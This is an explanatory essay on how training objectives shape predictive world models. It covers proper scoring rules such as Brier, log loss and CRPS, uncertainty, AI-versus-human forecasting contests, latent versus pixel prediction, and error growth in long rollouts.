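# Choosing what a predictive world model is trained for: accuracy, calibration, stability under shift, and their relation to truth

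## What a predictive world model is and what its training objective decides

A predictive world model is a learned system that takes a record of past events and predicts what happens next, or something that is already true but unobserved. Engineers build such models to rehearse a robot's movements, to generate video that a viewer can steer, or to stand in for the software on which an AI agent practices. They fit the model to recorded data by adjusting its parameters until a quantity they have chosen, called the training objective, stops improving. Two models with the same data and design can behave quite differently if one was trained to predict accurately and the other to make predictions that remain reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

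The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early world model. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues recount in *World Models* (2026), it was a module attached to a controller, and it learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The idea became influential in deep learning after 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside simulations generated by its own model. Researchers have since applied the name to so many kinds of system that it now has two senses.

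### A narrow sense and a broad one

In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a particular action, given the history so far. In the broad sense, it is any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, in pixels, text or some internal code, whether or not it takes actions into account. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* They accept both senses, but complain that researchers often present evidence about models in the broad sense as if it settled questions about models in the narrow sense.

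The clearest narrow cases come from robotics. The model in *DriftWorld* (2026) takes recent camera frames and a list of proposed robot actions, and outputs the frames that should follow. *World Action Planner* (2026) used a model of this kind with a real robot arm that had to pick a can off a table and place it in a basket. The model generated images of what two external cameras would see during a proposed movement. After training on a limited amount of simulated data and then on only 10 failed attempts in the real scene, it still correctly generated images of a successful placement, a movement absent from those attempts.

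The broad cases are video models. The base models in NVIDIA's Cosmos family continue a clip from its opening frames and take no actions as input, so *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classifies them as passive prediction. Some systems fall in between, such as Genie 4, Google DeepMind's newest world model, which lets a user change the scene by typing prompts while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists limitations including visual details that drift as a simulation goes on and a cap of about a minute of continuous interaction.

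The language world model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent's command and predicts, as text, what the computer would show in reply. For example, it writes the error message when the agent runs a Python script that needs too much memory, or the code for the checkout screen when the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone. An ordinary language model, which predicts the next word of any text, is a world model only in the broad sense. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that its training text is full of events, actions and consequences, so the model can learn something about how the world behaves from next-word prediction, even though no one designed it for that. A text world model has the more specific job of predicting how one given state would change after one candidate action, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026).

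Zhu writes the narrow kind as p(next observation | history, current action) and the broad kind, when only observations are available, as p(next observation | past observations). Both can be trained by the same rule, which is to maximize the probability of the observation that actually came next. But a model without the action as input averages over whatever people in the data did. If half the cars in some dashcam footage turn left at a junction and half turn right, such a model gives each turn a probability of 0.5. That is correct for the footage but doesn't tell a driver what will happen if they turn left. Greater realism doesn't solve this problem. *Most of the Way There* (2026) warns that a video generator can produce a plausible-looking interaction and still get wrong what a particular robot movement would do.

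### A forecast of rain

A toy weather forecast is small enough to check by hand. The air pressure is low on half of all days, and rain follows with probability 0.8. On the other half the pressure is high, and rain follows with probability 0.2. So it rains on half of all days. The model receives the barometer reading, low or high, and outputs a probability of rain. The best possible forecast from this reading alone is 0.8 on low-pressure days and 0.2 on high-pressure days.

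No action enters, so this is a world model in the broad sense only. Suppose, though, that somebody turns the needle to "low" by hand on a day picked at random. The chance of rain is then 0.5, because the needle does not move the air. A model that learned from the records of an untouched barometer would still output 0.8. Yu and colleagues mark the difference with the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which stands for setting something from outside:

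- P(rain | reading is low) = 0.8
- P(rain | do(reading is low)) = 0.5

Past records yield the second quantity only if nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, and if the records contain enough instances of the action. The barometer log doesn't meet the first condition, because air pressure moves the needle and also affects whether it rains.

### Loss, and testing on data held back

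A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction turned out to be. One example is the Brier score, which forecasters use for the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of a 0.8 chance of rain has a loss of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

A builder would like to minimize the model's average loss over all the days on which it might ever run. Nobody has data for all those days, so training minimizes the average loss over the recorded days, by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers in whichever direction lowers it. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, call the first average the risk, or expected loss, and the second the empirical risk, or training loss.

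These two averages can favor different models. Say the records contain only ten low-pressure days, and it happened to rain on nine of them. Here is what three ways of forecasting low-pressure days would cost:

| Forecast on low-pressure days | Average loss on the ten recorded days | Expected loss on new ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Memorize the ten outcomes; on a new day, copy one of them at random | 0 | 0.26 |

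Predicting 0.9 gives a lower training loss than the correct 0.8, and memorizing the recorded outcomes, if the model has room to, gives a lower loss than either. This is overfitting, meaning a low loss on the recorded data and a higher one on new data. But many very large neural networks fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well. Duarte and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the training procedure, which is more likely to produce some of the many exact fits than others.

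Since the training loss can mislead in this way, builders hold some data back. Usually, the model learns from a training set, and the builders use a validation set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training, then a test set to make the final estimate of the expected loss. Duarte and colleagues insist that the test set should never inform a decision about the model. If a team picks the best of fifty versions by test score, part of that version's score is luck.

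Held-out testing estimates a model's loss only on new data from the same source. For example, physicists often train a classifier on simulated detector readings, because with a simulator they know which particle produced each reading. Testing the classifier on more data from the same simulator can't measure how it performs where the simulator and the real detector disagree.

### Randomness in the world, ignorance in the model

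In the table, even the correct forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16. No amount of data brings that down, because rain on a low-pressure day really does go either way as far as the barometer can show. Whatever a model loses beyond 0.16 is the model's own doing. For the squared loss, Duarte and colleagues give the exact split. If one averages over all the training sets a builder might have drawn, then

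expected loss = noise + variance + squared bias.

Noise is the expected loss of 0.16 that remains even when a model forecasts the true probability of 0.8. Variance is the loss added by learning from a small sample. In a sample of ten low-pressure days, the share with rain has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, so a model that forecasts that share has an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.016 = 0.176. With a thousand such days, the added loss falls to 0.00016. Bias is the loss added when a model cannot express the right forecast. A model with no input for pressure can do no better than forecast 0.5 every day. Its expected loss is 0.25 however long the records are, with 0.16 from noise and 0.3² = 0.09 from bias.

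Uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from ignorance is called epistemic. By the test in *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact probability of each outcome, given the inputs, would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes were still possible. A forecast of a 0.8 chance of rain doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is behind it. One forecaster may have based it on a thousand low-pressure days, and another on five days, four of them wet.

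The line between chance and missing information depends on what the model can measure. Suppose we add a humidity sensor and find that half of the low-pressure days are humid, with a 0.95 probability of rain, and the other half have dry air, with a 0.65 probability. The average is still 0.8, but the lowest possible loss on low-pressure days drops from 0.16 to about 0.14, because some of what looked like chance was due to a missing input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is random to an onlooker but much less random to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct only relative to a chosen model of the situation.

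Some researchers would drop the two terms altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the usual way of drawing the distinction contradictory and proposes a replacement. The terms also cause confusion between fields. A physicist who repeats one experiment many times expects the statistical uncertainty to shrink and the systematic part to stay the same. This sounds like the reverse of the machine-learning usage, where more data cannot reduce the aleatoric ("statistical") part. For the rain forecast, the problem goes away once the inputs are fixed, so with the barometer as the only instrument, 0.16 measures the randomness.

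### Four things to want from the model

Accuracy means that the forecast probabilities are close to what happens on new days from the same source. Calibration means that rain falls on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability the model gives. Stability means that the model stays accurate or calibrated when the inputs or their statistics change, as they might in another city. Truth means that the model represents the world as it is, whether or not anyone ever observes a discrepancy. For example, a true model would represent the state of the air, but not the position of the needle, as affecting whether it rains.

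With unlimited data from one source and a flexible enough model, training would produce both accuracy and calibration. Minimizing the squared loss would lead to predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, which are calibrated and as accurate as a barometer allows. In practice, data and model size are limited. Yu and colleagues write that a model with finite capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, though they add that good planning does not require it to be. Some error will remain, and the training objective determines where it occurs.

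Suppose that in a second city, rain follows low pressure with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, and that the model is too small to distinguish the two cities. It must then give the same probability of rain for low-pressure days in both.

| Forecast on low-pressure days | Expected loss, first city | Expected loss, second city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

A builder who cares about the first city will choose an objective that leads the model to forecast a 0.8 chance of rain on low-pressure days. A builder who wants tolerable forecasts in both cities will prefer 0.7. That forecast is somewhat less accurate in the first city and miscalibrated in both, because neither city gets rain on 70% of low-pressure days.

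Sometimes an explicit number in the objective sets the ranking. Duarte and colleagues describe a method for making a classifier insensitive to conditions that physicists do not know exactly, such as an error in the simulated background. The builders also train a second network to predict those conditions from the classifier's output alone. The objective adds a penalty when the predictions are good, multiplied by a constant λ that the builders choose. At λ = 0, only the original loss counts. As λ grows, training accepts a higher original loss in exchange for outputs that vary less with the conditions. One model can have both the lowest original loss and the least sensitivity to the conditions only in special cases.

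## Predictive accuracy: what different scores reward

The Brier score is one of infinitely many ways to turn a forecast and an outcome into a loss, and some of the others would train a model to give wrong probabilities. One example is scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, illustrates the problem with a fair die. A forecaster who correctly gives a six a probability of 1/6 scores 0.72 per roll on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80 and one who says 0% scores 0.83. Training on this score would push a model's yes-or-no forecasts to 0 or 1.

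### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities do, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

where S(P, Q) is the expected loss of forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. A strictly proper rule allows equality only if P = Q. The word "strictly" matters, because a rule that gave every forecast a loss of zero would count as proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that proper rules encourage human forecasters to be honest. For a model in training, a strictly proper rule puts the lowest expected loss at the true probabilities and nowhere else.

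The Brier score passes this test. If it rains with probability q and the forecast is p, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. So

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the noise, and the term (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. On average,

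expected log loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the only minimum is again at p = q.

With more than two outcomes, let qᵢ be the true probability of outcome i and pᵢ the forecast. Then

Σ qᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) = Σ qᵢ ln(1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The left side is the expected log loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It can't be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. That gives

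Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0,

and the left side here is minus the divergence. It reaches zero only if every pᵢ equals qᵢ, so log loss is strictly proper for any number of outcomes. On a low-pressure day the entropy is 0.500. A forecast of 0.99 adds a divergence of 0.429, for an expected log loss of 0.929.

Many world models are already trained on log loss, because they are trained to maximize the probability of the observations that came next. This is the same as minimizing the summed log loss, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Waghmare and Ziegel also prove the result for forecasts that depend on inputs. With a strictly proper score, the average loss is lowest when the forecast is right for every input, except those with probability zero. That exception can be large for a world model. If the data contain no case of a robot throwing a cup, the training loss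 is the same whatever the model predicts about thrown cups.

### Outcomes on a scale

Log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, and takes no account of near misses. That is awkward for temperatures or positions. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does take distance into account, and Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular score in meteorology for numerical outcomes. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. If the outcome turns out to be y,

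CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. For any one threshold x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score on the question "Will the outcome be at most x?" The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

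where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is how far the draws fall from the outcome on average, and the second gives credit for spread. A model that can generate possible futures, but can't put a probability on each, can still receive this score. For positions in space, the energy score replaces the absolute differences with distances between points.

If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. A forecaster who is certain the temperature will be 20 degrees gets a CRPS of 1 if it is 21 and 10 if it is 30. Their log loss is infinite in both cases, because they gave both temperatures a probability of zero.

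### What each loss draws out of a model

A model often has to output a single number, and the best one depends on the loss. If the score is the share of correct answers, the best output is the most likely outcome. For squared error it is the mean, because the expected squared error of a guess c is the variance plus (mean − c)². For absolute error it is the median. Raising a guess slightly reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error by the same amount for every outcome below it, so raising it helps only while more than half the probability lies above it.

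*When Should a World Model Move?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that falls by 1 with probability 0.35, stays the same with probability 0.40 and rises by 3 with probability 0.25. The best forecast of the change is 0.4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. If the score penalizes guessing too low four times as heavily as guessing too high, the best forecast is 3. With the penalties reversed, it is −1. Under log loss, the best forecast is the three probabilities themselves, from which a user can calculate any of these answers.

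The mean can be a bad summary even when the model has learned it perfectly. If a ball rolls to a fork and ends up at −1 or +1 with equal probability, the best prediction under squared error is the mean, 0, where the ball never ends up. Its expected squared error is 1, compared with 2 for a guess of −1 or +1. Absolute error doesn't favor either outcome over 0, because every guess from −1 to +1 has an expected error of 1. A forecast that gives each side a probability of one half minimizes expected log loss. That forecast also has a better expected CRPS, 0.5 compared with 1 for any single guess from −1 to +1.

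Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, show the same failure on a toy data set whose outcomes fall into two separate bands. The mean lies far from the typical observation, and a symmetric interval around it covers empty space. TabPFN, a model that outputs a whole distribution, reproduced the two-band pattern well.

Log loss solves the problem only if the model can express two peaks. A model limited to bell curves would end up with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the highest probability density at 0, where the ball never goes. The rain forecasts avoid this problem because a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0 has a mean equal to its probability, so squared error recovers the whole distribution. For numerical outcomes in general, squared error is proper but not strictly proper. At the fork, for example, any forecast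 with a mean of 0 would get the same squared error.

### Three rain forecasters

Three forecasters can see the barometer. The first ignores it and always says 0.5. The second gives the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. The third is overconfident and says 0.99 and 0.01.

| Forecast, low / high pressure | Share correct | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
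| 0.8 / 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The share correct counts any forecast above 0.5 as a prediction of rain, so the correct forecaster and the overconfident one get the same score. The first forecaster has to toss a coin to make a prediction. The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, so they rank the correct forecaster first. The overconfident forecaster comes second on the Brier score but last on log loss.

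On four days out of five, the overconfident forecaster is right and beats the one who always says 0.5 by about 0.25 in Brier score or 0.68 in log loss. On the fifth day, the overconfident forecaster is wrong and does worse by 0.73 in Brier score or 3.91 in log loss. Over the five days, they come out ahead in Brier score, since four gains of 0.25 outweigh a loss of 0.73, but behind in log loss, where four gains of 0.68 don't make up for a loss of 3.91. If they forecast only 1 or 0, their Brier score would rise only to 0.20, but their log loss would be infinite.

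Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to choosing a score that fits the application. Since every trained model is imperfect, this disagreement matters more in practice than the guarantee that the true probabilities get the best expected score.

### Log loss or a bounded score

One way to choose a score is to consider who will use the forecasts. Suppose farmers can cover their hay at a cost c, or leave it out and lose 1 if it rains, and each covers it when the forecast probability of rain is above their own c. Their excess cost is the amount they pay beyond what they would have paid had they known the weather in advance. If the values of c are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average excess is exactly half the Brier score. Weighting each farmer by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives log loss instead. This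 weight grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, so log loss gives great weight to people for whom protection is almost free or costs almost as much as the damage. For such people, it can matter whether a forecast of 1% should have been 0.01%.

This makes log loss the better choice when rare events matter. Suppose a car's brakes fail on one trip in a thousand, and a model puts the probability at one in a hundred thousand. Its expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than a perfect forecaster's, but its expected log loss is 46% worse. A builder who compared models by Brier score could easily miss this hundredfold error.

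The same severity is a drawback when the records contain mistakes. If someone enters a wet day as dry, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.9999 receives a log loss of 9.2, thirteen times the loss for a forecast of 0.5. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, which is four times its value for a forecast of 0.5. With log loss, a few bad entries can decide which of two models looks better. One compromise is to cap the forecasts. Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log loss is 6.9. Even within that range, moving from 99% to 99.9% reduces the loss by only 0.009 when the forecaster is right and increases it by 2.3 when they are wrong.

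For a world model trained on plentiful, clean data, log loss is probably the sensible default, with a bounded score as a check if the test records are noisy, but the default is worth testing. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, on several proper scores separately. The choice of score changed how well the models predicted, and training on a given score did not always give the best result on that score. They suggest tuning the training score like any other setting and choosing the evaluation score to fit the decision at hand.

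### When nothing usually happens

Many states of the world rarely change from one moment to the next, and for these a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Xu and colleagues prove that it is a best forecast under absolute error whenever neither a rise nor a fall has a probability above one half. Under squared error, it is best only if the expected change is zero.

A model can be excellent at detecting when a change is likely and still have no better forecast than "no change". For example, a machine has a warning light that comes on one day in a hundred. The number of working parts drops by one with probability 0.4 on those days and never drops on other days. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen day with a drop gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen day without one, counting ties as half. The light's AUROC is 0.997, close to the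 maximum of 1. But even when the light is on, "no change" is the best forecast under absolute error, because it is right 60% of the time. The light does improve log loss. Someone who knows only how often drops occur has an expected log loss of 0.026, and using the light reduces it to 0.007.

Something similar happened when Xu and colleagues forecast problem inventory at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They tracked six kinds, such as aged or unsaleable goods, across 33 products over 56 days. Their detectors of coming changes had an average AUROC of about 0.8. But their forecasting model's average absolute error was 1.030 a day ahead, against 1.027 for a forecast of "no change", and 13.759 against 13.737 at 30 days. The model was hardly worse than predicting no change, but it was no better on this measure. The detectors might still help a manager decide which shelves to inspect.

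One remedy is to forecast a change only for groups of cases where separate data show that doing so reduces the loss. On 28,684 monthly series from a public forecasting competition, this meant forecasting a change for 14% of them. The average loss was 0.588, compared with 0.599 for never forecasting a change and 0.621 for always forecasting one.

### Testing accuracy on real events

A score means little without a baseline. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, anyone can get a Brier score of 0.01 by forecasting 0.01 every day. The best possible barometer reader in the rain example gets a worse score, 0.16. Metaculus rescales its log score so that giving every outcome the same probability earns 0 and a perfect yes-or-no forecast earns 100. Harder baselines include the long-run frequency, the last observed value and the price on a prediction market.

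The choice of baseline can change what a result means. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and warned that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters on those questions with someone who copies the market price supplied. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the copier, and none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters' median forecast and the leading AI system scored close to the copier, so parity on the market questions may mean only that both were about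 as good as the market price.

Another problem is leakage, where the answers to the test are in the training data. A language model trained on last year's news can "predict" last year's election from memory. One safeguard is to use questions whose answers haven't been published. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private. For forecasting, a stronger safeguard is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

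Metaculus runs contests of this kind between AI bots and professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It combined the forecasts within each team, the ten professionals and the ten best bots, mostly by taking medians, and compared the teams using scores based on the log score.

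The professionals' lead over the bots has almost disappeared. It fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 in the latest contest. If these points follow the scale of Metaculus's peer score, which multiplies differences in log score by 100, the professionals gave about 22% more probability to what happened in the 2025 contest, and about 0.3% more in the latest one. The summer lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the teams may still differ, since the 95% interval in spring ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

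The spring result also depended on scoring by margin. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions and would have won clearly on a count of wins, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which brought the averages close together. The leading bot in spring ran several news and web searches before forecasting and averaged over multiple runs, so its accuracy reflects the searches and averaging as well as what its models had learned in training.

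## What is predicted and how far ahead: observations, learned features and long rollouts

A rain forecast predicts whether it will rain, but the right target is less obvious for a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see. The next frame shows the gripper and the cup, but also the grain of the table and the glare of the ceiling lights. A builder can train the model to predict the whole frame, or only a summary of it that the model learns to make. The builder must also decide how many steps ahead to check the predictions, since a planner may need predictions of what happens after fifty actions.

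### Two targets

Let xₜ be the observation at step t and aₜ the action taken then. A model that predicts observations can use log loss:

observation loss = −ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ).

For text, this is the sum of the log losses on the tokens, the short chunks into which a language model divides text. For images, it amounts to squared pixel error if the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width for each pixel's value. Squared error favors a blurred average when several futures are possible.

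The alternative is to predict a latent representation, the internal vector into which an encoder h turns an observation. With zₜ = h(xₜ) and a predictor f,

latent loss = ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖².

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, are trained to predict latents, the features an encoder computes from its input. The encoder can discard details such as the grain of a table. Most video generators also predict latents, but their encoders are first trained to reconstruct frames, so the latents have to retain what is visible.

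A toy world in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) shows why a builder might want to leave out parts of the observation. Each observation contains 102 numbers. Two give a position, which shifts by exactly the action taken, and the other 100 are fresh random noise at every step. All have a variance of about 1. A perfect model has an expected squared error of 100, all of it from the noise, and a model that ignores the position has about 102. So only about 2% of the observation loss depends on the position, which is the only predictable part.

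### Collapse and its remedies

The latent loss compares a prediction with a target that the model also produces. Suppose the encoder outputs the same vector c for every observation, and the predictor always outputs c. The loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible, but a full cup and an empty one have the same latent. This is called collapse, and Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, say that the latent loss leads to it if used alone. Even without full collapse, halving every latent cuts the loss by three quarters without improving any prediction. An observation loss can't be lowered this way, because its target is the next frame, which the model can't change.

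One remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant during each update, so that training can lower the latent loss only by moving the prediction toward the target. Many systems compute the target with a target network, a copy of the encoder that receives no gradients and whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, but in practice training often avoids this solution. Maes and colleagues object that these methods have little theory behind them and in general don't minimize any well-defined objective.

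Their own system, LeWorldModel, adds a penalty on the distribution of the latents:

loss = latent loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty is small only if the latents are spread out like a bell curve in every direction. To compute it, LeWorldModel projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and tests the shape of the spread along each. A constant encoder fails every test. PLDM, an earlier system, has a seven-term objective that includes penalties on the variance of the features, whereas LeWorldModel has only λ to tune. But LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM on a task of moving between two rooms, perhaps because the latents of such a simple world can't easily form a bell curve in many dimensions.

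A contrastive loss avoids collapse by making the model pick out the true next latent among others. If all latents are the same, the model can do no better than chance. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, reports that a model trained this way matched Dreamer in ordinary scenes and did substantially better in scenes with distractions or natural video backgrounds. Dreamer is an agent that learns by practicing inside its own world model. Builders can also freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the predictor. The targets then can't change, but the predictor gets no information that the encoder leaves out.

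### What a latent loss cannot tell a builder

Even with these remedies, a predictor trained with squared loss on latents does not output probabilities. It outputs one vector, at best the mean of the possible next latents, which may not correspond to any frame. Some latent models do output distributions. Dreamer, for example, predicts probabilities for a set of learned codes, but converting these into a probability that the cup falls requires a decoder or some labeled examples.

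Comparing two models by their latent losses is also unreliable. If one encoder's latents are a tenth the size of another's, equally good predictions have a loss a hundred times lower. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared three latent measures with physical accuracy, which they measured by decoding predicted latents into positions and velocities. The rank correlation was 0.71 for raw distance, 0.78 for the angle between vectors and 0.81 for R², the share of the latents' variance that the predictions explain.

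R² corrects for scale but not for missing content. An encoder that recorded only the time on a wall clock could score almost perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also test whether a separate small network can read the physical state from the latents. The same problem arises in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, where An, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure whether a clean image and a distorted copy lead to the same predicted future. A constant encoder would get a perfect score, so they also require that different states remain distinguishable.

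### Pixels and latents compared

In the toy world, Scardecchia and Yang trained one encoder with a reconstruction loss and another with a contrastive loss, both with 100-dimensional latents. The contrastive encoder's errors on the position and the next latent were about 100 times lower, but its latents were nearly useless for reconstructing the observation. A third encoder, trained with both losses, reconstructed almost as well as the reconstruction-only encoder, and its next-latent error was almost 50 times lower.

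They then turned to videos of a robot arm. For a fair comparison, they trained each encoder until its reconstructions reached the same quality. Adding latent prediction to the encoder's training reduced the world model's pixel error by 3% on familiar kinds of video, 14% on videos from other robot setups and about 10% at the end of long rollouts. Adding a loss on future pixels barely helped. With latent prediction, however, the encoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the target reconstruction quality. Giving the decoder an earlier frame eased this conflict between prediction and reconstruction, because the latents no longer had to encode what stays the same between frames.

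With that decoder and equal training budgets, latent prediction cut the next-latent error by 80% compared with the standard method. The pixel error barely changed on familiar video, from 0.01434 to 0.01428, but fell by 24% on the other robot setups. Judging by latent error alone would have greatly overstated the improvement on familiar video.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed pixel reconstruction from Dreamer altogether and trained it to predict the encoding of each frame, with a stop-gradient on the target. They tested it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft:

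| World model | Crafter score |
| --- | --- |
| Dreamer, with reconstruction | 14.5% ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP, with latent prediction | 16.2% ± 2.1 |
| Neither loss | 3.2% ± 1.2 |

The first two are best read as a tie, because the Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements and Dreamer had the higher total reward, 11.7 to 9.8. A tie is still progress for methods without reconstruction, since two earlier versions of Dreamer without it had scored only 7.3% and 4.7%.

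The design of a latent model also affects planning. In *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on frozen encoders and measured how often a planner reached its goal. Encoders trained on still images did better than those trained on video, which they attributed to more precise information about where objects are. Their best combination reached the goal in 78.8% of attempts at a navigation task with a wall, compared with 64.1% for DINO-WM, an earlier latent model. On a block-pushing task, the rates were 70.2% and 66.0%.

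Latents can also save a lot of computation. LeWorldModel describes a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM and plans up to 48 times faster. For planning, latent prediction looks at least competitive, and it has a clear advantage in cluttered scenes. But the model needs an observation loss somewhere in its training if people or other programs have to inspect the predicted frames, or if the user needs probabilities of observable events.

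### How errors compound

A model trained to predict one step ahead can look further only by taking its own prediction as the next input. This is a rollout. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e, and the dynamics stretch any existing error by a factor of at most L. If Eₖ is the error after k steps, then

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L·Eₖ.

Starting from no error, the bounds are e, then e + Le, then e + Le + L²e. After H steps,

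E ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH if L = 1. With e = 0.01, the bound grows like this:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

L is below 1 for a ball settling into a bowl, so earlier errors shrink, and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, where a small lean grows into a large one. The bound is for the worst case, in which all the errors add in the same direction. If L = 1 and the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, well below the bound of 0.5.

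The bound has two versions, which suggest different remedies. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) take L from the real dynamics, so e has to cover the model's errors at states it has predicted itself. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) takes L from the learned model, so e only has to cover errors along the real path. A test on held-out data measures errors at real states. A model with a tiny test loss can therefore still drift, either because it is less accurate at the states its rollouts reach or because it magnifies small differences. A builder can address the first cause by training on more of those states and the second by making the model smoother.

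Predictions can drift quickly even in simple worlds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested Dreamer, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on a simulated cart with a swinging pole. When the models learned from images, all three models' predictions diverged from the true path within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. The latents encoded positions well but velocities much less accurately. When the researchers supplied the true velocities, TD-MPC2's R² after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%, but Dreamer didn't improve.

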